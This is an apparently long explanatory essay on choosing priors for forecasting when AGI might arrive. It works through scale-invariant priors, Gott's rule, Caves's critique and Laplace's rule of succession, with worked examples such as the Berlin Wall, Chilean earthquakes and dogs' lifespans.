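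The claim that only 1/t works in every unit has a gap. The equation c·f(ct) = f(t) requires two densities to be equal, but an improper prior fixes only the ratios between the weights of different periods, so multiplying it by a constant changes nothing. If the two sides need only be proportional, any power of t satisfies the condition. For example, a uniform prior over all positive waits gives 10 to 100 years ten times the weight of 1 to 10 years, and the ratio is the same if the periods are measured in days.

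A weighting of tⁿ over waits t becomes λ^(−n−2) over rates λ = 1/t, and the two exponents are equal only if n = −1. Requiring them to be equal takes a further premise, that someone ignorant about the wait is ignorant in the same way about its reciprocal. This is quite plausible for AI timelines, since nobody has a good reason to treat years as more natural than the share of the job that researchers finish each year.

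The last step fails outright if the forecaster wants probabilities, because 1/t has none to give until she adds bounds or data.

### Does a forecaster know any time scale?

The premise of total ignorance is the least believable one. Suppose someone tells a forecaster that transformative AI will arrive in "30" but doesn't give the unit. She will object to 30 seconds because nobody could build and deploy the system in that time, and to 30 million years because that is about a hundred times as long as our species has existed. The problem looks very different to her in different units, so she fails Jaynes's test for ignorance of scale. The definition of transformative AI also contains a rough time scale, since it refers to the industrial revolution, which took decades.

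She knows other relevant scales too. A research career lasts about 40 years and a human life about 80. A world economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years and becomes 19 times larger in a century. After a thousand years it would be about seven trillion times larger, which is hard to reconcile with the energy and materials within reach, so growth would have to slow long before then. The years 1 to 10 and 100 to 1,000 therefore don't look like the same problem on two scales. Today's researchers could do the work in the first period with resources not much greater than today's, whereas the work in the second would be done by their distant descendants in an economy that we can hardly picture.

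One could defend the premise by arguing that a forecaster can know a time scale without knowing how it bears on the problem. She knows how long a career is, but she may have no idea whether transformative AI will take a tenth of a career or ten careers. This seems right for the middle of the range and is a fair reason to spread belief broadly there, but it does not justify giving infinite weight to waits of less than a second. The course notes *Choosing priors* give a similar example from biology. Under a uniform prior over all possible speeds of kinesin, a protein that moves along fibres inside cells, it is more likely to travel faster than light than at a millionth of a metre per second.

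Jaynes accepted most of this. He wrote that a problem at the scale of an atom is never equivalent to the same problem at the scale of the galaxy, and that in practice we always know something about scale. But he compared complete ignorance to a point in Euclidean geometry, which is useful even though no physical point exists. He thought the argument for 1/t still held within the range where a person really is ignorant. A forecaster who knows only the ends of that range therefore gets the log-uniform prior.

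Jaynes called the unbounded version a "pre-prior", a starting point for building a realistic prior. The forecaster states what she knows, then chooses the distribution that fits it while departing as little as possible from 1/t. She takes her probabilities from that distribution, not from 1/t alone. Jaynes measures the departure with entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Suppose she is sure that the wait is between 1 and 1,000 years and thinks there is an 80% chance that it is under 100. The method spreads the 80% log-uniformly over 1 to 100 years and the other 20% log-uniformly over 100 to 1,000. Her chance of arrival before year 10 is then 40%, compared with 33% if she knew only the bounds.

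### With data and without

Statisticians mostly defend improper priors as approximations to proper priors with very wide bounds. If the data rule out extreme values, the choice of bounds hardly affects the result. Jeffreys noted that a scientist usually has a vague idea of the upper and lower limits on the likely size of her measurement errors, since she chose an instrument to suit them. But if the errors turn out to be far from both limits, cutting off the prior there makes a negligible difference.

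Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, use the example of earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile, which happened in 2010, 2014 and 2015. They assume a constant but unknown rate λ and start from the 1/λ prior. Two more earthquakes happened in the roughly 12 years after the first, so the posterior is proportional to λe^(−12λ). Its integral is finite, unlike the prior's, because the factor λ prevents divergence at low rates and the exponential prevents it at high rates. The chance of no such earthquake in the next 7.5 years is (12/19.5)², or 38%. Excluding all rates below one earthquake per thousand years would remove less than 0.01% of the posterior.

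Three earthquakes are enough to give an answer, but the choice of prior still matters. A uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake each month gives 24% instead of 38%. The choice matters less as the record grows. With 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, Sevilla and Erdil get 44% from the 1/λ prior and 40% from a uniform prior on the yearly chance.

Transformative AI has never happened, so the data supply no factor of λ to remove the infinity at very low rates, and the posterior from the 1/λ prior still cannot be normalized. Robert and colleagues say that Jeffreys overlooked the case where an event has never happened.

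They also warn against using improper priors to test one hypothesis against another. Suppose a forecaster wants to give a 20% chance to transformative AI being impossible and spread the other 80% over all positive waiting times in proportion to 1/t. She can't, because the weights on the waiting times have an infinite total, and no constant can scale it to 80%. If she leaves the total infinite, any finite weight on "impossible" amounts to a probability of zero, so she rules it out without any evidence. *Choosing priors* adds that in models with several layers of unknown quantities, an improper prior can lead to an improper posterior, which is often hard to notice.

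The notes recommend broad priors that rule out only absurd values, and describe a method called "betting the farm" for setting the limits. To guess the length of an unfamiliar bacterium, the writer starts from an absurdly small size and works up. He stops at 100 nanometres, the first size where he would no longer bet a year's salary that the bacterium is longer. He then works down from an absurdly large size in the same way and stops at one millimetre. His prior is log-normal, with 95% of its probability between these two sizes.

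A forecaster can do the same for AI. Suppose she would bet a year's salary that it won't arrive within a month, but would hesitate to bet that it won't arrive within a year. Suppose she would also bet that it will arrive within a million years and, as that period is shortened, first hesitates at 1,000 years. Her log-normal prior then has a median of 32 years and a standard deviation of 0.75 orders of magnitude. It gives a 25% chance of arrival before year 10 and a 2% chance of arrival within the first year. Both probabilities depend on where she hesitated, which depends on what she knows about computers, research and history.

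## What the absence of AGI so far tells us: Gott's rule

As of 2026, people have worked on AI for 70 years, counting from 1956, and most researchers would say that AGI does not exist yet. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for making a forecast from elapsed time alone.

### The Berlin Wall

In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls visiting the Berlin Wall on a summer holiday in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondering how long it would last. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations, but he had not come to see the Wall go up or come down, so he assumed that his visit fell at a random moment in its life. This gave him a 50% chance of seeing it during the middle half of that life. At the start of the middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over and three quarters would remain, so its future would be three times as long as its past. At the end, its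 future would be a third as long as its past. He told a friend there was a 50% chance that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later, in 1989.

Gott (1993) published the argument in *Nature*. He started from the Copernican principle, the idea that an observer is unlikely to be in a special place, and applied that idea to moments in time. He also switched from 50% to 95% intervals, which put the remaining time between 1/39 and 39 times the elapsed time. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so the 95% interval for its remaining time is 5,100 to 7.8 million years.

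The rule for any other interval takes one step. Let t be the elapsed time and T the total time. At least r years remain if t makes up no more than t/(t+r) of the total. If t is equally likely to be any share of T, then

P(remaining time ≥ r) = t / (t + r).

### The Bayesian version

Gott's original argument contains no prior. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves recounts that P. Buch objected to this in a letter to *Nature* and suggested a Bayesian version, which Gott then endorsed. The Bayesian version has three steps.

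1. The prior density for the total time is proportional to 1/T, the scale-invariant form.
2. If the total is T years and the forecaster looks at a random moment within it, the chance of finding any particular age t is 1/T per year. It is zero if T is less than t.
3. Multiplying the two gives a posterior density proportional to 1/T² for all T above t.

The integral of 1/T² from t to infinity is 1/t, so the density is t/T². Its integral from t + r to infinity is t/(t + r), which is Gott's rule.

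Ruling out totals below 70 years would, by itself, leave the 1/T prior improper. The second factor of 1/T makes the integral finite, and that factor comes entirely from the assumption that we are observing at a random moment.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, compares the calculation to a puzzle of Jeffreys's. A traveller arrives in a town of unknown size that numbers its trams from 1 upwards, and the first tram he sees is number 100. How many trams does the town have? If the prior on the number of trams, n, is proportional to 1/n, and the chance of seeing that particular tram is 1/n, there is a 50% chance of 200 or more trams and a 10% chance of 1,000 or more. For AI, the total number of trams corresponds to the number of years from 1956 until AGI, and the tram number he sees corresponds to the 70 years that have passed so far.

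### The forecast for AI

With t = 70, the chance that the wait ends within r years is r/(70 + r). That is 12.5% within 10 years, 50% within 70 years and 90% within 630 years. The 95% interval runs from 1.8 to 2,730 years. The mean is infinite, because each further factor of ten in total time adds 161 years to it.

Strictly, these forecasts are about when the wait for AGI will end. Gott notes that an observed period can end either because the thing itself ends or because nobody is left to observe it. The wait would also end if people gave up AI research or died out, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is somewhat below 12.5%.

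The calculation uses only one fact about AI, the year 1956. If someone dates serious work on fusion power to the same year, the rule gives a 12.5% chance of a commercial fusion plant within ten years. It gives the same chance for any other goal that people set in 1956 and have not reached. A forecaster who knows of any difference between these goals should expect to move away from the rule's answer.

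### Why the median recedes

| Year of the forecast | Elapsed time | Chance within ten years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1 year | 91% | 1958 |
| 1966 | 10 years | 50% | 1976 |
| 1996 | 40 years | 20% | 2036 |
| 2026 | 70 years | 12.5% | 2096 |
| 2036 | 80 years | 11% | 2116 |

For every year that passes without AGI, the median arrival date moves two years later. The median remaining wait always equals the elapsed time t, so each passing year makes the wait one year longer and also starts it one year later. The hazard rate is 1/t, so it falls from 1.4% a year in 2026 to 1.25% in 2036.

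This looks like a mistake. If a forecaster knows that in 2036 she will say 2116, it seems that she should say so now. But she does not know it, because there is a 12.5% chance that AGI will have arrived by then. Consider the probability that she gives to arrival by 2096, which is 50% today. If AGI arrives before 2036, it becomes 100%. If not, it falls to 60/140, or 43%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is

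0.125 × 100% + 0.875 × 43% = 50%.

The forecaster can't expect her probability to rise or fall on average. Her median date for AGI moves later only if AGI fails to arrive, and she has already allowed for that possibility.

A related worry is that someone who applies the rule afresh in 2036 goes back to the 1/T prior instead of updating her 2026 forecast. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland show that both methods give the same result. In 2026 the rule gives a 12.5% chance of arrival by 2036 and 56.25% by 2116, which leaves 43.75% for the years between. If nothing has happened by 2036, she updates by dividing that 43.75% by the remaining 87.5% and gets 50%, which is also what the rule gives when applied afresh that year.

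People often call this pattern, in which a longer past means a longer expected future, the Lindy effect. Gott illustrates it with the Seven Wonders of the World. Five of them were standing when the list was made in antiquity, and only the pyramids, by far the oldest, are still there. Monton and Kierland point out that this example is persuasive partly because we also assume that whatever kept the pyramids standing for so long, such as sturdy construction, will go on doing so. For AI, the equivalent is the difficulty of the problem. Seventy years without AGI suggest that the problem is hard, and a hard problem will probably take longer still.

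The top rows of the table are less appealing. In 1957 the rule gave a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Gott would not have used it then, because he excludes cases where someone has come to watch something begin. For example, he says a wedding guest should not conclude one minute after the vows that the marriage will probably be over within 39 minutes. But this exclusion raises the question of why a forecaster in 2026 should count as a random observer.

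### A random moment, or only survival?

The forecaster could learn less from the past 70 years than Gott supposes. The person in Davidson's thought experiment has been isolated since 1956 and hears each year that AGI does not exist yet. Because she has followed the wait from its first day, rather than joining it at a random moment, she would have reached its 70th year whether AGI was going to take 71 years or 7,000. She therefore only rules out total waits shorter than 70 years and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

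A forecaster who starts with a 1/T prior also has to set a longest possible value for T. With a limit of 7,000 years, her chance of arrival within the next ten years, after 70 years without AGI, is ln(80/70)/ln(7,000/70), or 2.9%. Gott's rule with the same limit gives 12.6%.

| Longest total time | Survival only: within ten years | Survival only: median remaining wait | Random moment: within ten years | Random moment: median remaining wait |
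|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 years | 5.8% | 151 years | 13.9% | 57 years |
| 7,000 years | 2.9% | 630 years | 12.6% | 69 years |
| 70,000 years | 1.9% | 2,144 years | 12.5% | 70 years |

The limit hardly affects the forecast that assumes a random moment, but it largely determines the one that uses survival alone. If AGI takes 7,000 years in total, only one moment in a hundred falls within the first 70 years, so an observer who assumes she is at a random moment and finds herself there has strong evidence against such a long wait, whereas survival alone is no evidence against it.

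Caves argues that the second treatment is right even for someone who does arrive at random. Suppose one project takes 100 years and another takes 1,000, and a visitor lands on a random date in a very long history. She is ten times as likely to land during the longer project. But if she does, she is only a tenth as likely to find it in its 70th year, because it has ten times as many years in which she might have arrived. The two effects cancel, so finding a project in its 70th year tells her only that it takes at least 70 years.

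Gott's Bayesian version includes only the second effect. When Caves includes both, the prior keeps its shape above 70 years, so Gott's rule follows only if the prior was already proportional to 1/T². Caves accepts that there is a case for calling this prior scale-free. If someone knows that a process is under way but knows no time scale for its past or its future, stretching both by the same factor should not change her beliefs. In his setting, this requires a prior proportional to 1/T².

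Gott and his defenders answer that the visitor's prior may already be about processes that are still going on. Monton and Kierland say that Caves applies the 1/T prior to all processes that ever occur. A forecaster could instead apply it only to those going on now, so that it already accounts for long processes being easier to come across. They find this reasonable, though they say that rationality does not require either choice. Gott makes a similar point with the trams. A person's home town is likely to be larger than a randomly chosen town, and someone with real data on town sizes should correct for that. But if he does not know the typical size of a town and uses a scale-invariant prior for it, his prior is still 1/n after the correction.

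So both sides can do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about which quantity the forecaster is ignorant of. Neither can show that the other has misread the evidence from 70 years without AGI.

For AI, it is more useful to ask how the observer came to be looking. Monton and Kierland imagine tourists who know that either all geysers erupt for an hour or all erupt for years, but don't know which. A bus takes them to see an eruption start and drives them away after a few minutes. They have learnt nothing about how long eruptions last, because they would have seen the same few minutes in either case. If the bus had instead happened to pass a geyser that had been erupting for a few minutes, this would favour the shorter duration, because chance visitors rarely catch a long eruption so early.

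Someone who has followed AI since 1956 is like a visitor who took the bus to see the geyser start. A forecaster in 2026 is not quite like that visitor, because she did not choose when to be born, but she is not much like a passer-by either. She could have looked up the history of AI at any age it had reached, and people living after AGI will be able to look back and see that the wait is over. Monton and Kierland quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who requires the period in which someone could make the observation to vary with the length of the process. She may also be asking about AGI now because AI has recently become impressive. That would make 2026 a special time to ask, but how special depends on what AI systems can do, and Gott's rule leaves out that evidence.

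Survival is therefore the safer reading of the past 70 years, because it does not require an account of how she came to ask. But it passes the whole problem back to the prior. With a prior proportional to 1/T^(k+1), for any k above zero, survival alone gives

P(remaining time ≥ r) = (t/(t + r))^k.

When k is 1, this is Gott's rule and gives a 12.5% chance of AGI within ten years. The chance is 6.5% when k is one half and 23% when k is 2. All of these priors are powers of T, so the argument from units gives no reason to prefer one. 12.5% is a reasonable estimate, but the 70 years without AGI are not evidence for choosing it over the others in this family.

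### Betting on old dogs

Caves also attacked the rule's results, using the example of a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. Gott's rule gives her a 50% chance of reaching 100 and a one-in-three chance of reaching 150.

To sharpen the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department in December 1999 and put a notarised list on file. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule, each dog had a 50% chance of living that long, so Gott could expect to win $3,000 overall and had only an 11% chance of losing money. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) reports that Gott declined, saying "I don't do bets", and that all six dogs had since died, so Caves would have won $6,000.

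Gott objected that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. He thought the rule should be tested on all 24 dogs and expected his 95% interval to be right for at least 22. Caves agreed that the rule works for a group chosen without regard to age, since about half the dogs in such a group will be in the first half of their lives. But this doesn't give a 12-year-old dog a 50% chance of reaching 24. In Caves's view, Gott makes predictions about individuals whose ages he knows, but wants to bet only on the group.

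Caves is right about this, and it matters for AI because a forecaster has a single wait of known age and no group. But his dog example is a weaker objection to her using the rule than it seems. Everyone knows roughly how long dogs live, so nobody should use a scale-free prior for them. Gott says the rule is most useful where no records of comparable lifetimes exist, and Caves concludes that it is the best bet when someone can't identify any time scale. He thinks this is rarely true of human affairs, which include AI research, because careers, generations and changes of management all set a scale.

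The rule's successes are also weaker evidence than they look. Gott tested his 95% interval on the 313 heads of state and government in office on the day *Nature* published his paper, and it was right in 94.55% of the 312 cases decided by 2003. He also tested it on 44 New York shows. When he wrote in 2007, 40 had closed, all within the limits. But the interval runs from 1/39 to 39 times the elapsed time, so these tests check only the two far ends of the distribution. The chance of AGI by 2036 depends on a different part of it.

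Caves recommends looking instead at the high probabilities the rule gives to long survival. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so the rule gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years. If established journals close at a constant rate of one in 60 per year, the chance is 13%. Caves admits that this rate is a guess, but even a rough time scale can change the answer considerably.

Gott's 1996 forecast about the Chicago White Sox is a closer parallel to AI, because it concerned how long an absence would last. The team had not won the World Series since 1917. His 95% interval for the next win ran from 1999 to 5077, and they won in 2005. Caves calculates that the rule gave only a 10% chance of a win by that year, whereas treating all 30 major-league clubs as equally likely to win each season would have given 26%. One win proves little, but the second figure had a better basis, because the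 number of competitors is better evidence of how often a team wins than the length of its drought. AI forecasters have no equally obvious substitute for elapsed time, and semi-informative priors are an attempt to find one.

### What remains of the rule

Monton and Kierland defend a weaker claim than Gott's. They imagine a visitor to a park who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that has been erupting for a few minutes and another that has been erupting for years. She should expect the second to go on for longer. They call this change a "Gott-like shift" and think it is often right even when Gott's exact numbers are not. For instance, a couple married for decades will probably stay together longer than a couple who married a few weeks ago, but we know too much about marriages to use a 1/T prior for them. For some things the shift goes the other way, as with adults, whose expected remaining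 life gets shorter as they age.

The direction and size of the shift depend on the prior. For AI, a longer wait lowers the hazard rate if the forecaster is mainly unsure how hard the problem is, as with any of the priors in the last formula. It could raise the hazard rate if she thinks the work is a long task of roughly known size, because each year then brings its completion nearer.

The philosopher Elliott Sober rejects even the weaker claim. According to Monton and Kierland, he treats the link between age and future duration as empirical, and thinks that someone without data should collect some instead of forecasting. They reply that he would then have to be no more surprised to see one geyser stop than the other. His position is consistent, since for all he knows, most geysers in the park last for a very long time and are now coming to an end. But it is hard to maintain in practice, and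 of little use to someone who has to plan before the data come in.

### When the clock starts

Even a forecaster who fully accepts Gott's rule has to decide when the wait for AGI began. That choice changes the forecast, whereas measuring the wait in days instead of years does not, because a 1/T prior is scale-invariant only about the date from which T is counted.

| Starting point | Elapsed time in 2026 | Chance within ten years | Median date |
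|---|---|---|---|
| 1837: Charles Babbage describes a general-purpose mechanical computer | 189 years | 5% | 2215 |
| 1956: the Dartmouth workshop | 70 years | 12.5% | 2096 |
| 2012: a neural network wins a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 14 years | 42% | 2040 |
| 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 4 years | 71% | 2030 |

All four rows apply the same rule to the same fact, that AGI has not arrived. The choice of starting point changes the ten-year figure more than any of the disputes about likelihoods do.

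Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* gives a good reason for starting the count in 1956: AGI has been one of the field's central aims since the Dartmouth workshop. One can argue for 2012 instead because today's systems descend from the neural networks that took over the field around then, so earlier work may not have been a serious attempt at the same thing. That argument is respectable, but it relies on a view about which methods will lead to AGI, and the 42% comes mostly from that view.

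Hindsight can also distort the choice of start date. AI has had many breakthroughs, and a forecaster who always counts from the latest one will always have a short elapsed time. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. Someone who started counting then would have given a 71% chance in 1990 that AGI would arrive by 2000. A forecaster who is unsure where to start can split the weight between several dates. Equal weights on 1956 and 2012 give a 27% chance of AGI within ten years. Counting researchers or computing power instead of years would also reduce the influence of the early decades without discarding them.

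The worst starting point a forecaster can choose is today, if she resets it every year, because she then ignores the years that have passed without AGI. Under the log-uniform prior over 1 to 1,000 years, a decade without AGI lowers the probability that it arrives in the next ten years from 33% to 15%. If she used that prior in 2016 and applies it afresh from 2026, she gets 33% again. What she has learnt about AI in the meantime might justify a figure above 15%, but she needs to argue for that separately.

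Reapplying Gott's rule every year avoids this fault, because the zero stays at 1956 and the elapsed time grows. Forecasts from the restarted prior contradict one another. If she restarts it every ten years, the chance of a century without AGI is two thirds to the tenth power, or 1.7%, whereas her original prior gave 33%. If she restarts it every year, the contradiction is even plainer. The prior rules out a wait of less than a year, so each January she gives AGI no chance of arriving in the next twelve months and a one-in-three chance of arriving within ten years.

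## Laplace's rule and the choice of time unit

Gott's rule starts from an unknown date, but a forecaster can start instead from an unknown yearly chance of AGI. She treats each year of research as one attempt, assumes that every attempt has the same chance p of success, and puts her prior on p. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives the forecast for someone who considers all values of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. Forecasters still use it for events with little or no track record.

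### One virtual success and one virtual failure

Suppose she has seen S successes in T trials, so that T now stands for the length of the record and not for the total wait. If the trials are independent, the chance of that record is p^S (1 − p)^(T−S). Her prior is flat, so her posterior is proportional to the same expression. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p over this posterior, which Zabell (1989) writes as

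∫ p^(S+1) (1 − p)^(T−S) dp / ∫ p^S (1 − p)^(T−S) dp = (S + 1)/(T + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives the same answer without calculus, using billiard balls. One ball rolls across a table and stops, and p is the share of the table to its left. T more balls then roll, and each one that stops to the left of the first counts as a success. The T + 1 balls leave T + 2 gaps, including the two at the ends. Every left-to-right order is equally likely, so the next ball has the same chance of landing in each gap. If S balls lie to the left of the first, then S + 1 of the gaps do too, and the next ball is a success with probability (S + 1)/(T + 2).

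The rule amounts to adding one virtual success and one virtual failure to the record and then taking the plain success rate. The virtual success keeps the forecast above zero for something that has never happened. After 70 years without AGI, the chance for the coming year is 1/72, or 1.4%. To look ten years ahead, the forecaster applies the rule once for each year and adds each new failure to the record. The chance of ten more failures is

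71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. This leaves a 12.3% chance of AGI within ten years. In general, after n failures the chance of m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

### Decades or years

A coin toss is a natural trial, but earthquakes and discoveries have no equivalent. Sevilla and Erdil show the trouble with two imaginary seismologists, Ada and Byron, whose region has just had a decade without an earthquake. They want to know the chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Ada counts the decade as one trial and gets 2/3. Byron counts it as ten yearly trials and gets

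11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21,

or 52%. Someone who cuts the decade into N equal parts gets (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which falls towards one half as N grows.

Ada and Byron have the same data, so the difference must come from their priors. A uniform prior on p gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however long that trial is. So before the record began, Ada gave a first decade without a success a chance of 1/2, while Byron gave it 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11.

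The same choice affects forecasts of AGI, but by very different amounts at different dates.

| Length of a trial | AGI by 1966, as seen in 1956 | AGI by 1976, as seen in 1966 | AGI by 2036, as seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50% | 33% | 11.1% |
| One year | 91% | 48% | 12.3% |
| One month | 99% | 50% | 12.5% |

In a discussion of Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that the time unit stops mattering once some time has passed. Assuming no AGI before 2028, he found a 10.4% chance of AGI by 2036 when counting in years and 10.2% when counting in days. The last column of the table supports his argument.

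Davidson agreed, but replied that the forecasts converge only after so long without AGI that Laplace's rule would have made its arrival by then very likely. Forecasts using yearly and monthly trials agree today only because both have been updated on 70 years without AGI. The rule initially gave that outcome a probability of 1/71 with yearly trials and 1/841 with monthly trials.

### A rate instead of trials

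Sevilla and Erdil avoid choosing a trial by modeling events as a *Poisson process*, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of no event in t years is then e^(−λt). They give λ the prior 1/λ, which has the same form in every unit of time.

The chance of seeing S events in T years is proportional to λ^S e^(−λT). Multiplying this by the prior gives a posterior proportional to

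λ^(S−1) e^(−λT),

which statisticians call a Gamma distribution. To find the chance of no event in the next t years, average e^(−λt) over it:

∫ λ^(S−1) e^(−λ(T+t)) dλ / ∫ λ^(S−1) e^(−λT) dλ = (T/(T + t))^S = (1 + t/T)^(−S).

Only the ratio t/T appears in the result, so the unit cancels. If Ada and Byron's region had had two earthquakes in ten years, both would calculate a (1/2)², or 25%, chance of no earthquakes in the next ten.

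### When nothing has happened yet

The region in the example had no earthquakes and AGI has not arrived, so S = 0 in both cases. The exponent is then zero, and (1 + t/T)^0 = 1 for every t. Taken literally, the formula assigns probability 1 to an unprecedented event never happening.

Sevilla and Erdil call this result absurd. It arises because the posterior is still improper: the 1/λ prior gives infinite weight to rates close to zero, and a record without events leaves that weight in place. If a forecaster excludes all rates below one per thousand years, 70 years without AGI leave a 5.8% chance of arrival in the next ten. If she excludes only rates below one per million years, the chance is 1.5%, and with a limit of one per trillion years it is 0.6%. As she lowers the limit toward zero, the chance also approaches zero, which is how the rule arrives at "never".

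Their repair is to add one virtual success, which changes the exponent from 0 to −1:

P(no event in the next t years) = (1 + t/T)^(−1) = T/(T + t).

This is Gott's rule, with T as the elapsed time and t as the further wait, so it gives the same forecasts for AGI. Sevilla and Erdil note that the virtual success has the same effect as assuming the observer is equally likely to look at any moment, as Gott did to derive the formula.

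If they added it only to empty records, a record with no earthquakes and a record with one would give the same forecast, since the exponent would be −1 in both cases. They therefore recommend adding it every time, which makes the exponent −(S + 1). They make an exception when someone starts the record at the earliest event she knows of. That event should not count, because she chose the period to include it. For example, if she knows only that Chile's last earthquake of magnitude 8 or more was seven years ago, she has an empty record of seven years, and the chance of another within 7.5 years is 7.5/14.5, or 52%.

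### Two arguments for the virtual success

The first argument, which Sevilla and Erdil credit to Eric Neyman, takes Laplace's rule and makes the trials shorter and shorter. Divide the T years of the record into N trials. The next t years then contain Nt/T trials, and the chance that all of them fail is

(N + 1)/(N(1 + t/T) + 1).

As N grows, this approaches 1/(1 + t/T). With S successes on record, the limit is (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1). *Laws of Succession*, on the blog Entropic Thoughts, works through a case with four successes in a year. The chance of no success in the following week is 90.7% with weekly trials, 90.8% with daily trials and 90.9% with one-minute trials. The limit also rounds to 90.9%.

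The limit removes the arbitrary unit but keeps Laplace's assumption that each trial starts with a 50% chance of success, so the prior chance of getting through any fixed period without a success falls to zero as the trials shrink. A uniform prior on the chance per tiny trial amounts to a uniform prior on the rate λ, which gives rates of 0.1 to 1 per year ten times the weight of rates from 0.01 to 0.1. The 1/λ prior gives the two ranges equal weight. Choosing the uniform prior instead adds information, because it makes low rates unlikely before anyone looks at the record. A uniform prior on the rate corresponds to a prior on the total wait proportional to one over its square. Caves showed that Gott's rule requires this prior if the forecaster learns only that the wait is not over.

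The second argument uses *Solomonoff induction*, a method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Sevilla and Erdil use what they call a very weak and restricted version, which considers only programs that print 0 for k steps and then 1 forever, where 1 means that the event has happened. The number k takes about log₂ k bits to write, and a simple way of marking where the number ends doubles this. The program's weight is then 2^(−2 log₂ k), or 1/k².

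After N zeros, only programs with k of at least N are left, and their weights add up to about 1/N. Those that print at least fN more zeros have a total weight of about 1/((1 + f)N). Dividing the second total by the first gives 1/(1 + f), which is the same formula with f = t/T.

Here the information comes from the code chosen for k. A more compact code writes k in about log₂ k + 2 log₂(log₂ k) bits. With that code, the chance of AGI within ten years is about 3% if each step is a year and 1.3% if each step is a day. Both figures are much lower than before, and the result still depends on the unit. Sevilla and Erdil also assume that the 1 comes eventually. Without that assumption, the program that prints zeros forever gains weight with every year without AGI, and they concede that their argument does not establish how likely it is that success is possible at all.

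Their two arguments reach the same formula because both assume a prior proportional to one over the square of the wait. Adding k virtual successes to a record with no successes gives (T/(T + t))^k, and the time unit cancels for every k, not only for k = 1. This family of forecasts includes Gott's rule. Jeffreys's prior for a chance of success corresponds to k = 1/2. Statisticians have not settled which prior to use in such cases. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) cites Bradley Efron's description of inference without prior information as "the most important unresolved problem in statistical inference".

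### Events that should take a long time

Davidson's main objection, in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, is that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. With yearly trials starting once a second country had nuclear weapons, it would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950. It would have given the same chance that the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003, would collapse within a year. People had good reasons at the time to reject both figures, which the rule doesn't account for. Davidson would replace the 50% with a lower first-trial probability based on comparable cases.

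Sevilla and Erdil agree, writing that their version is too aggressive whenever Laplace's rule is, because both include a virtual success. Their version does worst when a forecaster expects a long wait and has a short record. They advise against using it at all when the record is much shorter than the forecast period. That advice would exclude the forecast from 1957 of a 91% chance of AGI within ten years.

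Sempere questioned whether such early optimism was unreasonable. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Davidson accepted this as some reason for a higher starting probability, but not one as high as 50%. He had listed some of the best examples of fast and dramatic technical progress, which took more than 50 years on average, and his list left out the many projects that failed. A significant advance on language is also much less than AGI, so the organisers' hopes give the rule little support.

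Davidson would still accept the rule where the long record is the main evidence. For example, he expects Christianity to last mainly because it has already lasted 2,000 years. The rule is harder to justify for AGI, because people in 1956 already had reasons to expect that developing it would take a long time.

Assuming a constant chance can cause an error in the other direction. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that improving technology should make AGI more likely over time. If so, the failures of the 1950s and 1960s are weak evidence about the chance today, and a rule that counts them in full will underestimate that chance. The two errors partly offset each other, but they may not be the same size.

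### Is a uniform prior on probabilities sensible?

*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* argues against a uniform prior for three reasons. A uniform prior makes a chance between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many real processes rarely succeed. It also gives no probability to a process that always succeeds or always fails, and none to simple fractions such as exactly one half. The essay proposes a mixture that gives some weight to all three possibilities. The first reason matters most for AGI. Under a uniform prior, a forecaster in 1956 would have been 99% sure that the yearly chance was above 1%.

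A commenter on the essay argued that with enough repeated trials, the data outweigh any broad prior. The author replied that the prior matters in small samples and in forecasts that go far beyond the observed data. After 12 successes in a row, Laplace's rule gives the next trial a 93% chance of success, and the proposed mixture gives about 98%.

The seventy yearly trials for AGI give the commenter's view little support, because none of them succeeded. If the yearly chance is one in a thousand, the probability of 70 failures is 93%. If it is one in ten thousand, the probability is 99%. The record barely distinguishes between the two chances, although the second implies an average wait ten times as long, so a forecaster's view of which is more likely comes almost entirely from her prior.

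A uniform prior also gives zero probability to AGI never arriving. After n failures, the chance of m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which shrinks to zero as m grows, however large n is. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace the long debate about this feature. In 1847 the logician Augustus De Morgan noted that if 100 cases out of 1,100 have all gone one way, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the other 1,000 all doing the same. He thought this conflicted with how people actually reason but was correct for someone who knows only the 100 cases, and that someone who knows more should go beyond the rule.

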